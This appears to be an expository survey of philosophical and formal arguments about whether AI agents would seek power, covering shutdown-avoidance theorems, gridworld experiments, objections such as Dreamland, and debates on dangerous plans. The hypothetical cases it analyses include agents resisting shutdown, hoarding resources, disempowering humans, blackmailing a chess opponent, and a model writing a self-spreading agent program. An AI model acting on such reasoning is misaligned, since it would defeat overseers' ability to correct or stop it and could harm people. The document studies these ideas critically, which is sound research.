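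In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends the game, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escape, even though few resemble the game's own score. This preference for keeping options open can be harmless or even useful. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase reduces what it can do later.

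In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo computed power in gridworlds, which are simple maps of square cells that an agent moves between. They drew sets of rewards at random and worked out the optimal policy for each. In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had the most power at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. Its power was about the same at every junction, because it in effect counted only the cells next to it.

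With γ at 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions could offer the same number of immediate moves and still differ greatly in power. From one, the agent needed at least 10 steps to reach the far corner, while from the other it could reach any cell in 7 steps or fewer. The same pattern appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells.

If far-sighted agents value the same few places, they may compete for them. Harris and Suo also studied pairs of agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When the two had unrelated goals, what was useful to one tended to be bad for the other, and they competed unless the experimenters aligned their goals. In one case, a far-sighted agent valued being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor, but preferred not to do it because it would have had to stand at the corridor's mouth and give up its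 own options. These experiments come closer than the theorems to showing conflict with people, though they took place in small mazes where the agents had little to affect except each other.

### Resources, imperfect planners and trained agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had earlier proved related results by modelling resources directly, without counting goals. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. Resources such as energy, matter or technology make more actions available. An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

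Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that uses some resources but preserves them and produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region never lowers an agent's utility if the agent is indifferent to the region and has the necessary resources to spare. The result applies to any goal that is unaffected by what happens in the region, so it does not depend on what most goals are like.

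Suppose an agent cares only about building towers in one region, has 10 units of energy and needs one unit per tower. If it can borrow 2 idle units to build solar panels in another region and get them back with 5 more, it can build 15 towers instead of 10. But if it has room for only 10 towers, the extra energy is useless and leaving the other region alone is just as good. Gathering resources is therefore strictly better only when the agent can use them. The model assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that having resources is never harmful.

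Real agents do not find every option, so a state may offer less to a poor planner than to a good one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two states. From the first, an agent can easily reach two endings. From the second, it can reach three others, but almost all of the astronomically many actions lead to the same ending, and only one action leads to each of the other two.

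With random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. An agent that can find the three easy endings has 3/4, and a perfect planner that can find all five has 5/6. The weaker planner gains more power by going to the place with two easy endings, while the perfect planner gains more by going to the other place. Better planning therefore increases an agent's power even in the same environment, and can change which actions count as seeking power.

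*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It requires only that a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In a simple version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are death by ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome requires Pac-Man to survive.

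The general theorem quantifies "most". If every setting that leads to outcomes in A can be rearranged in n distinct ways that lead to outcomes in B, and no two of the rearranged settings are the same, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, though it still needs the skill to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare such an agent to someone who drives to a random destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random.

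Turner and Tadepalli connect the theorem to better planning by speculating that more impressive algorithms, including planning algorithms, are generally more retargetable. They discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however these items are rewarded. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will leave if a sword out there is worth more than the key inside. In their view, resisting shutdown would have served most reward functions, but the agents of 2022 didn't resist because they could not learn such complex behaviour.

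Developers do not choose goals at random from everything possible. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fitted this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

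In their theorem, the agent reaches a new state from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. It can either shut down or continue. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so shuffling those rewards produces other goals that fit the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours continuing. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one option over the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least nine tenths.

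A state is suitable if its expected number of discounted visits exceeds 1. For example, suppose an agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there. The discounted number of visits is 0.67 when γ is 0.8 and 3.87 when γ is 0.9, so the state is suitable only at the higher value. A longer horizon therefore increases n, and with it the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal chosen at random from those that fit the training, and that no reward is negative. They also let an agent collect the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect that reward forever. An agent that valued being switched off could therefore get little reward from it, which biases the model towards staying on. The theorem also assumes that the part of the goal that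 training did not determine is random, so it cannot show how a real training process would fill in that part.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad raises three objections to using these theorems in an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues are mostly about whether agents avoid shutdown, not whether they would disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would help a system that was already trying to take over, but does not by itself give a system any reason to try.

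Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that their definition of power measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which is useful even if the goal is to benefit humanity or save whales. He adds that a preference for keeping options open need not be strong enough to justify destroying everything else the agent values. Money would help him achieve many goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who says that disempowering humans might close off options.

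The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares fills part of this gap, because it concerns resources and covers goals that are indifferent to what happens in a region. But it assumes the indifference that Thorstad disputes, and his bank example is about an agent that does care what happens there. Avoiding shutdown would also be dangerous on its own if people were relying on the off-switch to correct other mistakes. A system with a moderately bad objective might do little harm in a week but a great deal if its operators couldn't then stop it. So the theorems are relevant to how bad an error could become, even if they don't explain the error. How far an agent would go also depends on what it could gain, and Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that could obtain nearly absolute power.

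### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the theorems lead to an absurd conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and it only does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer. According to the same theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

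Adding a third door to the two-door example can show how strong the effect is. Suppose this door leads to 90 dream states with independent random rewards. A very far-sighted agent then has 100 final states to choose from, and it ends up in Dreamland 90% of the time and in one of the nine states beyond the corridor only 9% of the time. If the agent values all the dream states equally, they count as one state, so it enters Dreamland 9% of the time and chooses the corridor 82% of the time.

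Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If agents would be drawn to Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by building one. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are all much the same, then the number of states does not predict what it will do, and the number of states outside shutdown is no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

The second answer is more plausible, and it shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines states. For instance, if each state includes a record of all past actions, every possible history becomes a separate state. If the agent also always has the same number of actions, including ones that have no effect after shutdown, its options branch the same way from every state. With independent random rewards, every state then has the same power, and avoiding shutdown no longer has an advantage.

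A defender can reply that useful AI systems will have goals about the outside world, because people build them to do things there. A system with the goal of curing cancer or increasing revenue gains nothing from 90 ways of counting sheep, and both Dreamland and shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. This is a good reason to expect such a system to avoid both. But it is Russell's argument about the coffee robot again, and it depends on what the goals are about rather than how many are on each side.

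### Relabelled goals and trained networks

Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. In the example with two rooms, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both inner states on the left at 2, both on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and R2 would make it go right, and swapping those of shutdown and L1 would make it go left. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the swapped values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them.

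Thorstad illustrates this with a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and helping has the highest value in only six. This does not mean the person had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would lower the share of assignments in which helping is best, without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks an intelligent system with imperfect but reasonable training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

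Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But in his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that most agents' goals conflict with human goals, and that his theorems therefore suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction".

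Turner has since rejected this use of the theorems, and says the thousands of hours he spent proving them were misdirected. He mainly objects that they treat a reward function as what an agent wants. In modern reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters. A network that has been rewarded for certain behaviour will tend to behave that way, but it may not value reward or plan to get more of it. Turner also no longer accepts that we can predict which goal or network training will produce by counting the possibilities, and he includes his own theorems among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant.

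His work with Tadepalli avoids part of this criticism. Their theorem can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its setting and the trained network's behaviour as its output. It then applies even if the network doesn't aim at reward, as long as different rewards would have trained it to bring about different outcomes. But the theorem still counts all rearrangements of the reward function equally, while developers choose their rewards carefully and test the results.

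Defenders can also explain why training might favour the dangerous cases, so that they would not need to count how many goals favour power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned, far-reaching goals would behave well in training as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, rewarding good behaviour would not reliably remove such goals. But the argument assumes the system already has far-reaching goals, so it needs a separate explanation of how training produces them.

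Turner's change of mind also applies only to some systems. He denies that these arguments are evidence that a network will start scheming on its own after learning to predict text and receiving some light training on human feedback. He sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and he still worries about people turning models into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects. Those systems get their goals partly from their instructions, and whether shutdown would interfere with a goal depends on the task and on how the system pursues it.

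## How far a rational agent would go to gain power

An agent can have a use for power and still not seek it, or seek only a little. Thorstad separates three claims: Goal Realization (power would help with many goals), Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue power) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently).

None of these claims implies the next. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because although he could use the money, he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline to pursue something that would be very useful for one of them. Agents that do pursue it may also stop early. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination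 unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

The example shows that the inferences are invalid, but Thorstad holds back because of human values. A system with an incomplete objective might lack comparable values. Philosophers have therefore asked what a rational agent would do if its goals were random.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants Bostrom that a superintelligent agent will have desires, and that unless designers choose them carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible world, which is a complete way things could turn out. Each world's number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the other worlds' numbers. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected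 utility, which is found by multiplying each world's number by the probability of that world if the agent performs the act, then adding the results.

Gallow says an agent is biased towards one of n acts if its chance of choosing that act is greater than 1/n. Such a bias can be tiny. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

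In a one-off decision, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. No act can therefore have more than a 50% chance of being the best, because the best act must beat every alternative. Gallow also proves that, when the agent may care about which act it performs, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, where n is the number of acts. This minimum is 25% for three acts but just under 0.1% for eleven. With eleven options, the chance that seizing power is best could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 50%.

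Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected utility is usually close to average. An act whose result is certain is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best. Suppose one act leads to a single world, a second gives two worlds an equal chance, and a third gives four worlds an equal chance. If desires follow a normal distribution, the chances that each act is the best are about 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

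Although humans are hard to predict, Gallow argues that a plan to eliminate them could be less predictable than leaving them alone, because its outcome would depend on how they responded. An agent that improves its own intelligence may also leave more to chance, because it can't know in advance what it would choose afterwards.

A rational agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers, while changing them leads to only one. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. But the bias depends on the situation. An agent that wants to press a button as often as possible might do best by acquiring a desire that leads it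 to press it.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This is an objection to calling the change irrational, but it weakens Gallow's prediction less, because his agent uses its present desires to compare the future in which they change with the future in which they don't.

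The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes have independent random values and nothing else matters, the agent will pass up the first prize 90% of the time, just as the far-sighted agent with two doors usually chose the corridor. This holds whether the agent commits to a plan at the start or works backwards from what it expects to choose later.

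A bias towards acts that could lead to further choices can favour acts that risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan therefore has a ten in eleven chance of playing, even though four rounds would more likely than not kill it.

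Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources or upgrading itself would only delay the delivery. Even an agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose the atoms in people's bodies. Gallow concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, and that researchers need to study which desires real systems are likely to have.

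### Long sequences of choices

In an exchange in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, which a model of one-off decisions cannot capture. He described an agent that makes a million small changes to the world, but could instead use its first step to develop technology that makes all its later changes bigger. Any two complete sequences of actions may be equally likely to be preferred, as Gallow proved, but nearly all the best sequences could still begin with the technology.

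A small example shows how both can be true. An agent has ten steps to move a counter that starts at 0, and it cares only about where the counter ends up. An ordinary step moves the counter by at most 1, so the counter can end on any of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10. If the agent spends its first step building a tool that allows moves of up to 10, the counter can end on any of the 181 whole numbers from −90 to 90. If the agent's values for these 181 numbers are independent and random, there is an 88% chance that it needs the tool to reach the number it values most. Yet for any two plans that end on different numbers, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

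Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one model. He thought two of the biases he had described would conflict in Gillen's case, because more plans begin with the technology but those plans may leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger. In the example with the counter, the result of every move is certain, so nothing offsets the advantage of the tool.

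The example assumes that the agent cares only about the result. As with the theorems on reward functions, the advantage could disappear if the agent gave every complete history its own random value, which Gallow's model allows. Gillen's objection is therefore strong for systems that people build to produce results, but it depends on what those systems want.

### Four definitions of power

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, and defends it against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and the agent has more power at positions in the tree from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

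Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out and almost never produces a function that assigns every outcome the same value. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. Something is a weakly convergent goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more of it than less, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more of it with probability 1.

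He then compares four senses in which position X might give an agent more power than position Y:

| Definition | What X offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that Y offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond Y's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping some outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping some outcomes | Strict |

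To illustrate inclusion, suppose an agent can guarantee outcome A or B in position Y, and A, B or C in position X. If it values all three differently, it prefers X when C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it is indifferent and chooses either position with equal probability, so overall it chooses X two times out of three.

Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose that in Y the three outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, while in X it can raise the chance of any one of them to a half, with the others at a quarter each. Any agent that values the outcomes unequally will choose X, because there it can make its favourite more likely. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might give an agent this kind of general advantage, though he admits that this is a good deal idealised.

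In practice, one option rarely contains everything another offers, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares ranges of lotteries after swapping outcomes, so that power does not depend on which outcomes an agent can influence. This comparison, called permuted inclusion, covers more cases but predicts less. In one example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power by this measure, but an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

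Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful only as cost-free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show what agents would give up for power. Under interiority, any random agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position.

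His results also support some of the goals for which Gallow found no general bias, including survival. A dead agent can have no further effect, and a living one could usually get the same lottery over outcomes by doing nothing. When it can, survival is at least as good as death for any utility function. But this holds only if the agent does not care about being alive or dead for its own sake. Gallow lets agents care about such things, and about how they reach a result, which largely explains why the two philosophers come to different conclusions.

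Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have strong aversions to particular actions. He suspects that the weaker forms of convergence would still hold, because someone who knew nothing about an agent's preferences would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That reasoning would not apply to a system whose developers had trained it to avoid seeking power.

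### Why power does not rank every option

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent would prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, a "shield" lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. In the other, a "booster" lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

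An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the shield and about 0.92 with the booster, so it chooses the shield. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is about 0.11 with the shield and 0.25 with the booster, so it chooses the booster. Ranking the two positions by power therefore can't predict both choices.

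To predict the choice, one would therefore need to know something about how the agent's values are distributed, though not necessarily which outcomes it values. Most real choices involve such trade-offs, and Tarsney allows that we might learn little about them from convergence.

### Near-absolute power

These trade-offs disappear for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. With absolute power, the agent could also produce any lottery by choosing between outcomes at random. Absolute power therefore includes everything any other position offers. An agent with both the shield and the booster at full strength does not have to choose between them.

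Suppose each agent's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Absolute power is then worth 1 to every agent, even one that is hard to please. If an agent has nearly absolute power, and can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 99%, its position is worth at least 0.99, and it will prefer that position to any alternative worth less. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

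Whether an agent would try also depends on what it stands to lose. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, v the value of its prospects if it does not try, and c the cost of trying. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, the attempt is worthwhile when q is greater than v + c. The lowest chance of success that would justify an attempt is then:

| Prospects without an attempt (v) | No cost | Cost of 0.2 |
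|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 90% | No chance is high enough |

The table shows how better planning could change an agent's behaviour without changing its goals. An agent with v at 0.5 and no cost of trying would cooperate when its chance of success was 10%, but would try to seize power once that chance reached 60%. Its cooperation while weak would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do when strong. If v were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across agents and trying had no cost, the share of agents that would try would equal the chance of success.

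The last row matches Tarsney's exceptions, which are agents that already have very good prospects and agents that would lose a great deal by seeking power. Greater capability might also raise v, since a better planner can often achieve more by acceptable means. If a system could cure cancer through ordinary research, it would gain little from taking over the hospitals. Greater capability therefore makes an attempt more attractive only if it improves the chance of success by more than it improves the alternative.

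An agent's chance of gaining power also depends on how capable it is compared with those who would resist it. Tarsney contrasts an agent that could gain nearly absolute power with one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have no hope of it. In such a world, pursuing power is risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life. If several AI systems improved together and kept one another in check, each could plan far better than any human and still have little chance of taking over.

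Tarsney adds that gaining power need not mean taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of the others. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal, so his results do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

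Gallow stresses that an act can be more likely than others without being likely, but Tarsney says an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would be very bad for it. Answering this would require well-founded assumptions about the agent's utility function.

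### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the idea that acquiring resources serves almost any goal. Philosophers generally agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. On this view, Bostrom's argument requires that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin argues that this is false on both of the main accounts of what "promotes" means.

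On the most common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have struggled to say more likely than what. They cannot always compare the action with doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will be hired only if she does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes her goal of getting the job, although it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would. To solve this, Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

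He illustrates the difference with a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is probably more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. This gives him a reason to prefer eating people, but it should worry us only if he has no other options. Likewise, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. This is dangerous only if the agent has no moderate option, and people could provide one by making moderate resources easy to get.

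Sharadin denies the worrying claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. He says he would have the same chance of buying a stick of gum with one dollar as with a million, and that great wealth would defeat the goal of being middle class.

On the other account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach. But owning another million dollars does not bring the world closer to one where Sharadin has bought his gum. On this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal involves having them.

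A defender can reply that a strong planner would look for even tiny improvements in its chance of success. For example, extra money might protect Sharadin against a sudden rise in the price of gum. This is a good reply if the agent cares about nothing else and has unlimited time. But when getting the resources takes time or carries risks, the delay or risk easily outweighs a small gain in reliability. Sharadin suspects that any reasons to seek extra resources would be very weak.

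Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are harder for his argument to handle, because an agent could always use more resources. He answers that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them, since pursuing them is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and failure can be more devastating. He would gladly have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them.

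Whether a rational agent would seek extreme resources depends on its goal and its chance of getting them. Suppose an agent with moderate resources has a 99% chance of calculating a million digits. With extreme resources it could calculate a billion, but if it tries to get them and fails, it will calculate none. If it values every digit equally, it should try whenever its chance of success is above about one in a thousand. If it wants only a million digits, it should try only if its chance is above 99%. As planning improves, an agent with the open-ended goal could therefore start seeking extreme resources long before an agent with the limited goal.

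Sharadin says nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. The risk from actual systems depends largely on how often developers give them open-ended goals. The example of a company that tells a system to increase the company's revenue suggests that some developers will, unless they also specify how much revenue is enough.

### Whether capability makes power cheaper

Gallow also distinguishes between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Some people have told him that this would not hold for a superintelligence, because it could acquire resources, technology and greater intelligence much more easily than a human could, and so would be more willing to pursue them.

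Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. If intelligence can be combined with almost any desires, as Bostrom holds, nobody can infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it will mind these costs less. The agent might hate interrupting its calculations, or it might care about the people in its way.

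The reply is right about costs that come from disliking the act itself, but other costs depend on what the act uses up. Time, energy and computing power are useful for many goals, and a better planner can often get the same result with less of them and is less likely to fail. If Gallow could become a billionaire in an afternoon with no risk, the reasons he gives for not trying would disappear. Capability can therefore raise q and lower part of c in the table, whatever the agent's goals.

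Thorstad's bank robbery example is different because it already assumes that he would get away with it. He refrains because the robbery would harm others, and becoming better at robbing banks would not make him care about them less. The argument that better planning reduces difficulty and risk therefore works against Gallow's example but not against Thorstad's. An agent that gives enough weight to avoiding human disempowerment would have a reason to refrain however easy a takeover became. If an agent's objective leaves this out, difficulty and risk might be the only obstacles, and both shrink as the agent plans better.

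Some philosophers still think the danger follows from convergence. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. They list this as one of three challenges to the hope that alignment will keep humanity safe. The other two are that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record, so their case does not rest on convergence alone. Thorstad, building on Gallow, argues that convergence alone could not support such a case, because showing that agents will seek power in a harmful way requires assumptions about how they learn, what environments they train in and what they come to want.

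## Whether the danger lies in the plans or in the planner

Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe think they can make their case without assuming anything about AI systems' goals. They think dangerous steps are so common in plans for achieving very hard things that any system able to find such plans is dangerous. In the purest version of this argument, Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines picking a random plan, weighted by length, from all those that could be written in a formal language, such as a programming language. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhuman technological goal, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

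Bensinger's reasons concern the task: emulating a brain is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats. People are both, because their bodies contain useful matter and they could build a rival AI. Bensinger thinks the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous for these reasons. He says people find this hard to believe because nearly all the impressive plans they know of came from humans, who have similar values and ways of thinking.

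### How length affects the count

Bensinger gives no formula for the weighting. A common one halves a plan's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a plan 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight.

Safe plans could be rare. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blogger's paraphrase of a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, discusses a hypothetical list of every plan that would cure cancer. Wentworth says that a process for pursuing a goal takes few bits to describe, while human values take many, so most plans on the list would gather resources in ways that are bad for people. He stresses that he has only listed plans, without mentioning any agent that chooses or acts.

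But length can also count against dangerous plans, because gathering resources and removing threats are extra steps. Suppose these steps add 20 bits to a plan's length. Plans that include them will outweigh simpler ones among the successes only if they are more than a million times as likely to succeed. That is impossible if the simpler plans work half the time. If the simpler plans work only once in ten million tries and the longer ones nearly always work, the longer ones outweigh them by about ten to one. Bensinger's claim is therefore more plausible for extremely hard tasks, which are the ones he has in mind.

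The AI researcher Richard Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by keeping its structure but replacing the cure for cancer with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. Ngo was willing to grant the argument for taking over the galaxy, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. He guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Defenders of the argument therefore need to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

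One commenter suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the rest of the world. A chess program can choose only between legal moves. A system that knew about the world and wanted the surest route to victory might instead hint to its grandmaster opponent that it knew about his affair. Both systems have the same task, but the second has far more actions available. Ngo replied that this does not explain why the danger begins at one level of difficulty rather than half or twice that. He wanted to know how agent-like the first system able to do a given task would be. He thought a system might surpass humans at science while remaining much worse than them at taking over the world, because evolution shaped humans more for building civilisations than for mathematics or science.

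### Plans that people carry out

If dangerous plans are the problem, it might not help to build an AI that only writes plans and leaves people to decide whether to use them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021. Shah summarised Yudkowsky's view: the plan itself is risky, because if the system optimised it for a goal that people did not intend, and they carried it out without understanding it, they could cause their own extinction. Yudkowsky agreed that the proposal would not be much safer if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. His example was a plan for building tiny machines atom by atom, with megabytes of instructions that no human could check.

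Shah thought the separation would still help up to a point, because a plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out did not notice where it was leading. A system that acts for itself does not need people to carry out its plan.

Plans for long projects may also need to include a planner. A commenter on Wentworth's argument pointed out that scientists cannot decide in advance how to respond to every possible result. If each experiment could turn out in ten ways, a complete plan for 20 experiments in a row would need 10²⁰ branches. A plan to run an AI that chooses each next experiment would be much shorter, but people would then have to trust that AI. The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, because researchers might find one through fast trial and error.

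### A model with no wants

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Veedrac, tells a story in which a harmless system produces a dangerous plan. The system is a language model that predicts text extremely well but has no wants. It remembers nothing from one run to the next and can do only about as much thinking at a time as a person does in ten seconds. Its training never gave it a reason to gather resources.

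A user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. To write this program, the model needs only to know that language models can turn simple ideas into code and to judge that this would be effective. But the program would be an agent if someone ran it, because it has a goal and takes steps to achieve it.

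The user in the story does not run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if they had. The program could have crashed or placed a few unwanted orders. But some of the model's answers might have included the observation that the work needed better coordination. The program could then have produced a growing number of other programs that improved one another, spread to nearby computers and stored their results in a shared database, without the model becoming any smarter.

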